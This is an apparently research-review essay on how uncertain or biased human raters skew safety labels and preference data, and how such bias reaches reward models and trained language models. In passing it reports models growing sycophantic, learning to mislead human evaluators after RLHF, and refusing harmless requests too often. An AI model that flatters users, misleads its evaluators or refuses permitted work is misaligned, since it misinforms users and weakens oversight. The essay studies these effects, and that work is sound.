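Starting both sliders at the midpoint produces a tie if a rater leaves them untouched, but it introduces bias if the rater moves only one. The average score in PRISM is 65, so an untouched response will usually seem worse than one that somebody rated. Suppose a layperson gives the model's answer to the surgery question a 65 because it sounds careful, then leaves the doctor's answer at 50 because it is too technical to judge. The data then contain a 15-point preference for the misleading answer.

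If raters more often skip the responses they see last, this default would also create a position bias. The released data cannot show whether that happened, because they list the responses in random order rather than in their on-screen order.

Researchers still use this format. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) adopted it to compare ratings of spoken and written responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original raters back to score conversations with four models on sliders from 0 to 100. These raters also ranked the four models, giving a second measure of their preferences that does not depend on where the slider's handle started.

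On a harm scale, the slider's starting point could bias a whole dataset. If the handle starts at "harmless", raters who leave it there or stop dragging too soon will make content look safer than they would have judged it with more thought. Starting the handle at "harmful" will have the opposite effect.

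## Do unsure raters call content unsafe or prefer refusals?

An analysis of the PluriHarms dataset found that raters whose scores were less consistent also rated content as less harmful. If inconsistency comes from doubt, then doubt makes raters more permissive. Many people would expect doubt to make raters cautious, since missing a real danger usually seems worse than flagging something harmless. But the assumption that inconsistency comes from doubt is questionable, and the other available data point in both directions.

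### Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores

Li and colleagues gave every PluriHarms rater the same 150 prompts, so a rater's average can't be low because they got milder prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues later gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median. The less consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.19 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Inconsistency and average harm score had a strong negative correlation (-0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters are systematically more permissive, rather than varying randomly around a shared average.

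Two of their headline figures look too large. They write that filtering out the inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

They also write that filtering flips the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To test this, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether the majority called it harmful, with a cut-off at 50. They drew from all raters, then from the consistent half, then from the inconsistent half. Compared with the full group, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) with only consistent raters and for 11 with only inconsistent ones. The published 18.6 per cent seems to add the two counts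 together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Some of the 17 would probably also have flipped with a random half of the raters, because prompts that split opinion evenly are sensitive to any change in the group.

### Does the measure pick out unsure raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues calculate what they call the inconsistency ratio as follows:

1. Three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or economic stability. A prompt belongs to a theme only if all three models agree.
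2. For each rater, and each theme in which that rater scored at least five prompts, the researchers calculate the variance of the scores.
3. They draw random sets of the same size from all of that rater's scores and calculate the average variance of those sets.
4. They divide the variance within the theme by the variance of the random sets.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

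An obvious objection is that a strict rater has less room to be inconsistent. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't vary much. The third step partly answers this, because such a rater's random sets will also vary little, and the ratio need not be low. But the correction fails if the top of the scale squeezes some themes more than others. The table shows three imaginary raters who would all give exactly the same scores if asked again:

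| Rater | Five prompts on violence | Five prompts on finance | Average score | Ratio, violence | Ratio, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 67 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Judges by topic | 90 for all five | 40 for all five | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rater judges every prompt as the lenient one does but adds 20 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100. On violence, this cuts the ratio by more than half, because three scores end up at 100 while the finance scores keep the overall variance high. On finance, the ratio rises a little. The average of the two ratios falls from 0.20 to 0.17, so the strict rater looks more consistent without being any more reliable. The difference would be larger in a dataset where most themes are severe, and it could reverse in one where most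 are mild, because many of the lenient rater's scores would be 0.

A more serious problem is that the third rater, who ignores everything but the topic, gets a perfect score for consistency, while the lenient rater, who notices differences between violent prompts, gets a worse one. Li and colleagues chose prompts that differ in this way. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and the final 150 prompts include at most two versions of any one starting prompt, mostly from the middle of the range. If every theme ran evenly from harmless to harmful, a perfectly reliable rater would have a ratio of 1. Real ratios were fairly close to that, with a baseline of 0.87 in Ghafouri and colleagues' regression.

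It is also natural for an unsure rater to judge by topic. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a nuclear reactor may score every reactor prompt at 90 because the subject sounds dangerous. That rater is cautious because of doubt, as commonly expected, and would probably be in the consistent half. The PluriHarms result could therefore appear even if doubt makes people stricter.

Random scoring alone is unlikely to explain the less consistent raters' lower scores. If the consistent raters averaged 70 and random scores averaged 50, the less consistent raters would have to score about two-thirds of the prompts at random to average 13 points lower. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these raters had passed attention checks and could distinguish clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. So they probably use the scale differently, whether or not they feel unsure.

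The analysis also compares different people, and a lenient rater may be lenient about every prompt, including clear-cut ones. To measure the effect of doubt, researchers would have to compare the scores the same rater gives when sure and when unsure. Sorting people by consistency is a poor substitute, because the ratio depends more on the theme than on the person. In the regression, the variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters.

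Survey researchers use education as a rough sign of how hard people find a question, and using it here leads to a different answer in the same dataset. Raters with less education gave higher harm scores, so if less education means more doubt, the more doubtful raters were more cautious. However, all the personal traits that Li and colleagues tested together explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores, and people with different levels of education may also hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear link between education and the inconsistency ratio, so these two supposed signs of doubt do not measure the same thing.

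### The same request in different words

Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts come closer to a within-person test. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words, so a rater with a settled view should score them about equally.

| Request | Raters | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters whose scores differ by more than 30 |
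|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large swings were much more common on the two technical requests, where more raters presumably lacked the knowledge to judge. On the app, more than a fifth of the raters changed their scores by over 30 points between wordings, but the averages stayed almost equal. Some raters found the first wording far more harmful and others the second, so the swings cancelled out, as random errors tend to do.

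Most of the rating changes between the two reactor prompts went in the same direction. The prompt with the higher average rating asks for steps to override the controls while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first simply sounds more alarming. An unsure rater who judges a prompt by how it sounds could lean either way, depending on who wrote it.

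Scores near either end of the scale also have more room to err in one direction than the other. A rater who would give a prompt 95 after careful thought can err upwards by only 5 points but downwards by 95. Hasty or confused scores therefore tend to lower the average for very harmful prompts and raise it for harmless ones. Unsure raters who choose the middle of the scale have the same effect. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which had people rate pairs of prompts and images from 0 to 4, found that some demographic groups favoured the ends of the scale and others the middle. A habit of choosing the middle looks permissive when most items are harmful and cautious when most are harmless.

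### What happens when raters can answer "Unsure"?

*DICES Dataset* avoids some of these problems by letting raters record their doubt. In its smaller collection, 104 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Of the 36,400 overall verdicts, just over 60 per cent were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure. The last figure probably understates how often raters had doubts, because a "Yes" to any of the 16 safety questions overrode every "Unsure".

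This rule can also make raters look cautious when they are not. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "Yes" to 2 per cent of the questions, and these errors are independent. With 16 questions, the rater will call 28 per cent of safe conversations unsafe. If the error rate is 5 per cent, the figure rises to 56 per cent.

Even with this push towards "unsafe", the crowd was more permissive than the experts. A trust and safety specialist labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. In 30 per cent of the conversations, the expert label was unsafe but most of the crowd said safe. The reverse happened in 4 per cent. If people with less training are more often unsure, this is some evidence that unsure raters lean towards "safe". But the experts were Google employees who write the guidelines for raters, and they may have had stricter standards. Majority voting also exaggerates the gap,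 since a conversation that 45 out of 100 raters call unsafe is counted as safe.

The DICES figures don't show which way the unsure raters leaned, because someone who clicks "Unsure" doesn't record whether they would have chosen safe or unsafe if forced to pick. Before the safety questions, raters said whether the conversation was about a topic they knew, so researchers might find a clue by checking whether the same person says "unsafe" more often about unfamiliar topics. The published analysis compares demographic groups instead.

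*LionGuard* (2024) describes a filter for unsafe text in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Language models labelled the training data, and 95 people in Singapore then checked 11,997 of the texts by labelling them too, with three people per text. They could choose "I Don't Know" if they did not understand a text. The human raters tended to label more texts unsafe than the models did, and all three agreed on whether a text was safe or unsafe only 52.9 per cent of the time.

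Scattered false alarms could explain such low agreement on safe texts. If each rater independently flags one safe text in five, all three will call a safe text safe only 51 per cent of the time. But the language models' labels may have been too lenient, in which case the human raters were right to flag more. Raters could also say that they didn't understand a text, so the extra "unsafe" labels may come mostly from raters who thought they did.

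Some raters have definite reasons for flagging safe responses. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a short set of rules to each rater's DICES labels. A rule might be that the rater calls a response unsafe when the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They fitted another set to the expert labels and looked for rules that only the individual rater seemed to follow.

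Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's last reply, and marked responses unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since this could invite the user to continue. That view was defensible, and the guidelines did not address it. Raters in both groups could have been sure of their judgments.

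By design, this method's rules can push a prediction only towards "unsafe", so it finds only reasons for flagging. It could not explain the much larger number of conversations in which the crowd was more permissive than the experts.

### Instructions can set the direction

An unsure rater who has read the guidelines may follow whatever they prescribe for doubtful cases. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety benchmark for chatbots published by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Under the benchmark's guideline, a response is unsafe only if it contains something unsafe. A rater who has a vague worry but can't point to anything in the text should then answer "safe". The same rater would answer "unsafe" under a guideline to flag responses when in doubt.

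Raters who know equally little can therefore err in opposite directions, depending on the guideline. A layperson following the MLCommons rule would pass the model's misleading answer to the surgery question, but the same layperson, if told to flag when in doubt, would flag both that answer and the doctor's correct one.

Safety data from raters without precise instructions can also make a model overly cautious, according to OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, a method that scores responses against written rules. This fits the idea that people choose the cautious option when nobody tells them what counts as unsafe. It could equally happen if raters confidently applied strict standards of their own and the developer never told them that needless refusals were a fault.

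Ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people each judged about 50 AI-generated images. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently saw more harm to others than to themselves.

An image from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" drew 28 marks for violence and only 4 for "not harmful". Several comments show that raters knew the picture was meant to show paint but flagged it because other viewers might misread it. One wrote that some people could see it as violent, although the description called it paint, and another that most people would assume it was blood. At least some of the violence marks therefore don't fit the expected pattern, in which people see something ambiguous and assume the worst. If raters are told to consider the most easily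 upset viewer, they can be sure of what an image shows and still call it harmful.

### Do raters prefer refusals?

Calling content unsafe and preferring a refusal are separate judgements. A rater may think a request is risky and still prefer a careful answer to a flat refusal. Another may see no danger but choose the refusal because it can't contain a mistake. Evidence about safety labels therefore doesn't show which of two responses an unsure rater will choose.

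The best-known case is Anthropic's early work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. In 2022 the company reported that its raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistants often declined to discuss controversial questions. The task itself favoured evasion, because raters trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful of two responses, and a reply that says almost nothing is rarely the more harmful one. The raters would have produced the same tendency even if they had been certain about every pair.

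Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters called a response unsafe because the chatbot had deflected or changed the topic instead of openly refusing or correcting the user. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters as a group called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The experts treated such deflections as safe. So a cautious rater may prefer an explicit refusal to a friendly evasion, and labeling both as "refusals" in a dataset would hide the difference.

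In another example, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. The college-educated raters as a group called the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. The raters with more schooling were stricter here, the opposite of the overall pattern in PluriHarms. The researchers picked this one conversation to illustrate a difference between groups, so it can't show which pattern is more common. It does suggest that people who know less about a subject may miss a possible danger altogether and so answer "safe" without feeling any doubt.

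Comparing paid safety raters with ordinary users, such as the visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena, would not by itself show whether doubt makes raters too cautious. Safety raters might choose refusals far more often than users do even if both groups were equally sure of their choices. Users usually vote on answers to their own questions, so they have an obvious reason to dislike a refusal. Safety raters judge other people's requests, often deliberately provocative ones, under a developer's rules.

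None of these studies isolates unsure raters. A direct test would show people pairs of responses, one answering a request and one refusing it, make them choose one, and ask how sure they are. It would need both harmless requests that sound dangerous and dangerous requests that sound harmless, because a rater who always picks the refusal when unsure would look overcautious if tested only on the first kind and well informed if tested only on the second.

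## When does the bias cancel out, and when does it reach the model?

Developers usually count on averaging to remove raters' mistakes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) states the underlying assumption that, although no single rater knows what the whole population prefers, each label is an unbiased draw from that preference. Unsure raters who lean to one side break this assumption. The harm depends on what they lean towards. A reward model can learn to prefer refusals because it scores the text of a response, but it can't directly learn to prefer whichever response came first because it has no information about where responses appeared on the screen.

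### Position bias when the order is random

Let d be the quality gap between responses A and B as the rater perceives it, and let s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater without position bias chooses A with probability s(d). Now suppose the rater adds an offset b to whichever response comes first. The probability of choosing A becomes s(d + b) when A comes first and s(d - b) when it comes second. If a coin toss decides the order, the share of labels that favour A is

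½ × [s(d + b) + s(d - b)]

With d = 1 and b = 0.5, A wins 81.8 per cent of the time when it is shown first and 62.2 per cent when it is shown second. The average is 72.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent without the bias. A reward model that fits these labels exactly puts A ahead by 0.94 instead of 1.

The better response keeps its lead however large the offset is, because the average exceeds 50 per cent whenever s(d + b) is larger than s(b - d), which is true for any positive d. Two equal responses still split the labels evenly. But a large offset makes the lead much smaller. At b = 3, A wins only 55.1 per cent of the labels and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.20. A developer would then need about 390 labels for A's lead to reach two standard errors, compared with about 17 at b = 0.5.

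If raters lean more when they are unsure, the offset will be small on easy comparisons and large on hard ones. The reward model will therefore underestimate the difference between good and bad answers most on hard questions.

Within a single pair, the bias cancels only if different raters see the responses in different orders. With b = 0.5, if three raters see two equal responses in the same order, the first response wins the majority vote 68 per cent of the time. But across thousands of pairs in random order, the bias doesn't favour any kind of response.

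Position bias does not cancel out when position is correlated with something in the text. Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one and always shows the new model's answer second, and the raters favour the second response by 0.5. That offset is added to the new model's score, so its answers win 55 per cent of the comparisons even if they are worse by 0.3. The reward model has no record of position, but it can learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as longer paragraphs. A partial imbalance has a smaller effect. If the two models are equally good and the new one comes second 60 per cent of the time, it wins 52.4 per cent of the comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, stronger models may have written the second response more often. If so, any position bias would have been added to their lead.

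### Bias that follows the content

Shuffling the order of the answers does not remove a preference for refusals, because the preference applies in either position. For example, when a harmless request sounds dangerous, the compliant answer may be better by 0.3, but doubt may make raters add 0.5 to the refusal. The refusal then leads by 0.2 and wins s(0.2), or 55 per cent, of single votes.

A majority vote makes this worse. If three raters vote independently and each chooses the refusal with probability p, it wins the majority with probability p²(3 - 2p), which is 57 per cent here. The table shows how often the compliant answer wins as the number of raters grows:

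| Raters per pair | No bias | Doubt adds 0.5 to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 3 | 61% | 43% |
| 101 | 93% | 16% |

Adding raters helps when each of them is right more than half the time. Otherwise it makes the wrong label more certain and the error look bigger. A reward model fitted to single votes will score the refusal 0.2 higher than the alternative. That lead grows to 0.3 if the model is fitted to three-rater majorities, and to about 1.7 with 101 raters.

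The bias reverses the result only when it is larger than the gap the raters perceive. If the compliant answer seemed better by 1, it would still win 62 per cent of single votes. Close pairs therefore flip first. These flips can matter even when little separates the responses, because a reward model applies what it learns to other prompts, and many small wins for refusals can train it to score refusals higher in general. A pair can also seem close only because the raters lack knowledge, as with the surgery question, and then even a slight preference for careful wording can decide the label.

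Usually only some of the labels come from unsure raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of a bias that affects only some labels. They write about raters strained by distressing material, and they present that bias as a hypothesis to test, but the arithmetic is the same for doubt. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points towards one kind of response, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Labels for two equal responses then split 53 to 47, which gives a fitted gap of 0.12.

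Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar mistakes. This doesn't change the 3-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### How training enlarges a small gap

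When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, giving one response an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies its odds against another response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds barely change when λ = 1, but they rise by a factor of 3.3 when λ = 0.1. At that lower penalty, a model that used to give two responses equally often will give the favoured one 77 per cent of the time, so a 3-point shift in the labels becomes a 27-point shift in the model's behaviour.

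In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when such a bias reaches the model. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they take every comparison between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, convert the share of votes for agreement into log-odds, and average the results. If raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and this average is positive, the reward model will score agreement higher on average. Lightly training the language model to increase that reward then makes it more sycophantic.

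Agreement can win most of the comparisons and still score lower than correction overall. If agreement gets 55 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons and 5 per cent in a tenth, its average log-odds are about -0.11, so the reward model scores the corrections higher on average. A near-unanimous vote from raters who know the answer can therefore outweigh many slight majorities from raters who don't. This doesn't prevent the bias on a prompt where none of the raters can check the facts.

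Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more candidates, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others. This supports the idea that bias in the reward can reach a model's answers, but it doesn't show that unsure raters created that bias. The bias could also come from raters who share the user's mistake or prefer responses that sound supportive.

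### What raters go by when they cannot check

Like agreement and refusal, confident wording and length are features a rater can see without knowing whether an answer is right. Many studies find that people like long, confident answers, but such answers are often better, so the useful evidence comes from studies that also measured or varied how well people could check the answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Online raters marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The raters missed factual errors in general, and more when the wording was assertive. They also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in normally worded ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious responses,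 partly because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

A separate group scored overall quality, and a third group scored assertiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the errors that raters missed are better evidence of a bias than this correlation. But those raters may have been confident in their mistakes rather than unsure.

Raters in an earlier part of the study agreed much more about whether a response was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was factually wrong (0.64). Refusing a reasonable request also lowered the quality score more than any other type of error. These were everyday tasks, such as summarising a news article, so raters had little reason to think a refusal was the safe choice.

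Wu and Aji also converted their crowd raters' and experts' judgments of deliberately flawed answers into Elo ratings. The Elo system comes from chess and uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

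These ratings imply that crowd raters would prefer the long, wrong answer to the short, correct one 58 per cent of the time, while experts would prefer the short, correct one 69 per cent of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Adding major errors lowered the rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. These figures suggest that the experts liked length about as much as the crowd did but gave errors far more weight. In the terms used above, the offset b was similar for both groups, and the perceived gap d was larger for the experts. However, the expert ratings come from only 200 comparisons, and when Wu and Aji counted choices by length directly, the experts were the group least drawn to longer answers.

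It is also doubtful that the crowd raters were unsure. The "major errors" included advice to treat stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and a recommendation for "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Most people who read this advice can see that something is wrong with it, so inattention is at least as likely an explanation as uncertainty.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) varied expertise more directly. Experts reviewed cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether an answer was relevant. After seeing the judge's reasoning, they could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call it a reasonable difference of opinion. Deep experts, who were working within their own field, and near experts, who were working close to it, kept their verdicts about equally often, in 15 to 17 per cent of cases. But the near experts switched to the judge's verdict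 significantly more often, while the deep experts mostly called the difference subjective. This fits the idea that people who know less are more easily swayed by a plausible argument, although the experts here were reconsidering a verdict they had already given.

Time limits make checking harder too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The experiment shows that training can make wrong answers harder to detect. It doesn't show how much extra time would help, because it compares models before and after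 training rather than short and long time limits.

Long answers can also make unsure raters confident without good reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims without any help reported low confidence. With aids such as retrieved passages, people's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong. A rater who starts out unsure may therefore record a wrong judgment with confidence.

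Length doesn't always sway people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked American graduates how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were, before and after they read a model's reasoning. Longer reasoning barely changed their ratings, lowering them very slightly. Length may matter less when people can judge the answer for themselves, but the study didn't test this by comparing easy questions with hard ones.

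Raters also do not all fall back on the same cue. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to programming requests, and several said afterwards that they had skimmed parts of very long responses and used rules of thumb. Two raters agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on the original prompts, but only 40.0 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on versions with extra personal requirements, which were longer and often more technical. If everyone had picked the longer answer, agreement would have stayed high. The samples were small, but the raters' shortcuts evidently differed, and errors that differ between raters partly cancel out.

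### Training on labels with patterned errors

Researchers usually test how well training withstands bad labels by reversing a fixed share of them at random, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Random reversals have much the same effect as position bias when responses are shown in random order. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, a 73.1 per cent preference for the better response falls to 63.9 per cent, which is still a majority.

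Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. In ordinary classification tasks, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that even a small share of wrong labels significantly reduced accuracy when the errors depended on an item's features and fell where they did most harm. When errors were uniform, accuracy held up until the share of wrong labels reached a tipping point. The experiments on preference labels described below all use errors that the researchers created.

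Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated comparisons with a known true preference and reversed 10 to 40 per cent of the labels. They then measured the angle between the true preference and the one that standard training learned, where zero means the directions match exactly. The angle was about 9 degrees with correct labels. It averaged 22 degrees with random reversals and 34 degrees when the reversals were concentrated on comparisons with a feature unrelated to quality. With concentrated reversals, the angle reached 58 degrees at a 40 per cent error rate, and correcting for the overall error rate left the average at 34 degrees.

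The extra damage appeared only when the features had a lopsided distribution. When the distribution was symmetrical, errors on opposite sides cancelled and the results resembled those for random reversals. The 22-degree figure comes from symmetrical features and the 34-degree figure from lopsided ones, so the two settings differ in their feature distribution as well as their pattern of errors. But with correct labels, training did almost equally well in both.

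Two experiments with language models point the same way. Luo and colleagues trained a model on the UltraFeedback dataset after reversing labels at random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used features such as the length of the responses to decide which labels to reverse. Both used direct preference optimization and then measured how often the trained model ranked a fresh pair correctly:

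| Labels reversed | Random, UltraFeedback (Luo) | Feature-dependent, UltraFeedback (Xu) | Feature-dependent, HH Golden (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 64.8% | 58.6% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 65.3% | 55.4% | 73.3% |
| 40% | not tested | 51.9% | 58.6% |

On UltraFeedback, reversing 30 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points when the errors were random and by 12.8 points when they depended on features. These figures come from different teams, which used different models and test sets, so only the broad contrast is reliable.

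Accuracy also gives an incomplete picture. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random errors barely changed accuracy but clearly made the model's writing worse. An automated judge preferred the answers of a model trained with 30 per cent errors to those of a model trained on the original labels only 34.5 per cent of the time. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, the trained model beat the model it started from 67.0 per cent of the time when no labels were reversed. That rate fell to 56.4 per cent with a fifth of the labels reversed, then rose to about 64 per cent with two-fifths reversed, even though accuracy kept falling.

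Neither experiment closely imitates an unsure rater. Before reversing any labels, Xu and colleagues removed the pairs with the closest scores, which are the pairs raters are most often unsure about. Their length features were the average length and the size of the length difference, which determine where errors occur but don't consistently favour the longer or shorter response.

A systematic error can also be nearly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in raters' grades, meant to represent raters who use the grading scale differently, had little effect on a reward model. But the model's score on a standard benchmark fell from 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones to 0.757 with half replaced. If a consistent shift doesn't depend on what a response contains, it doesn't train the reward model to favour one kind of response.

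Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) come closest to imitating a content-tied bias in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with UltraFeedback pairs that contained no bold text, then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the label always favoured the bold one. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind, where a model with no formatting bias would choose the bold version half the time. The reward model chose it 57.5 per cent of the time without the added pairs and 88.0 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent of the data. In the same test with lists, the figure rose from 51.0 to 77.5 per cent.

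Language models trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and lists, so the bias passed through both stages of training. But the added pairs made the bias unusually easy to learn, because only the formatting could explain the label and the researchers had removed every other example of the format. In real data, some raters can judge the content and will mark down a well-formatted wrong answer, so the same share of biased labels would probably have a smaller effect.

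## How can the bias be detected in a dataset?

The easiest test uses labels the developer already has. If the dataset records which response came first, the developer can count how often raters chose the response in each position. Other tests take more work because they need extra labels, trusted answers or a special interface. But they can help show whether raters favor one position for itself or because the responses there are better, and whether unsure raters cause the pattern.

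### Counting wins by position

When a coin toss decides the order, each position should win about half of the comparisons that have a winner. If the favoured position's true share is p, a standard test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean with about

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p))) / (p - 0.5)]²

independent labels. The number rises steeply as the lean gets smaller:

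| True share for the favoured position | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53.3% (as in HelpSteer2-Preference) | 1,800 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51.1% (as in the Gallup surveys) | 16,200 |

If a small study finds no bias, that is weak evidence that there is none. With 200 labels, the size of Wu and Aji's expert sample, the test would fail to detect a true share of 53.3 per cent about 85 per cent of the time. With the roughly 2,940 labels from de Langis and colleagues, it would detect that share about 95 per cent of the time, but it would detect a share of 52 per cent only 58 per cent of the time.

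Confident labels also make the bias of unsure raters harder to detect. Suppose one label in five comes from an unsure rater who picks the first response 60 per cent of the time, and everyone else ignores position. Raters then pick the first response 52 per cent of the time overall, and the test needs 4,900 labels. If the dataset marks which labels are unsure, about 190 of those are enough, which a project would collect in its first 970 labels.

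These figures assume independent labels. If three raters see each pair in the same order and their choices have a correlation of 0.25, the developer needs about 1.5 times as many labels, or 2,700 instead of 1,800. Randomizing the order separately for each rater avoids this problem, because raters who prefer the same response will then often click different positions.

Counting how often raters choose each position can't separate the effect of position from that of quality unless the responses were shown in random order. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. Leaving out ties, they preferred response A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements on every criterion except safety. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the preference on overall quality, which had about 1,900 judgements without ties. But the pairs for each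 prompt came from the same five models, and if responses from the stronger models tended to be placed as A, their quality would produce the same result.

An average close to zero can also mislead. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the mean verdict was -0.003 with a standard deviation of 1.95, and Wang and colleagues conclude that position bias is low because the mean is small relative to the standard deviation. By that test, HelpSteer2-Preference, with a mean of 0.065, looks unbiased too, even though Response 2 clearly won more often. It is more useful to compare the mean with its standard error, which is about 0.01 for HelpSteer3-Preference and 0.02 for HelpSteer2-Preference. Only the HelpSteer2-Preference mean is clearly different from zero.

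### Showing pairs in both orders

When raters judge the same pairs in both orders, the consistency rate doesn't show which position they favour, so a developer also needs to count how often each position won both times. If there is no tie option, and the first position won both times on a share F of the pairs and the second on a share S, then

share of all choices that went to the first position = 50% + (F - S)/2

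Two of the AI judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested show the difference. The judges could declare ties, which explains most of the remaining cases:

| AI judge | Same verdict in both orders | First position won twice | Second position won twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |

By consistency alone the two judges look alike, but only GPT-4o-mini clearly favours a position.

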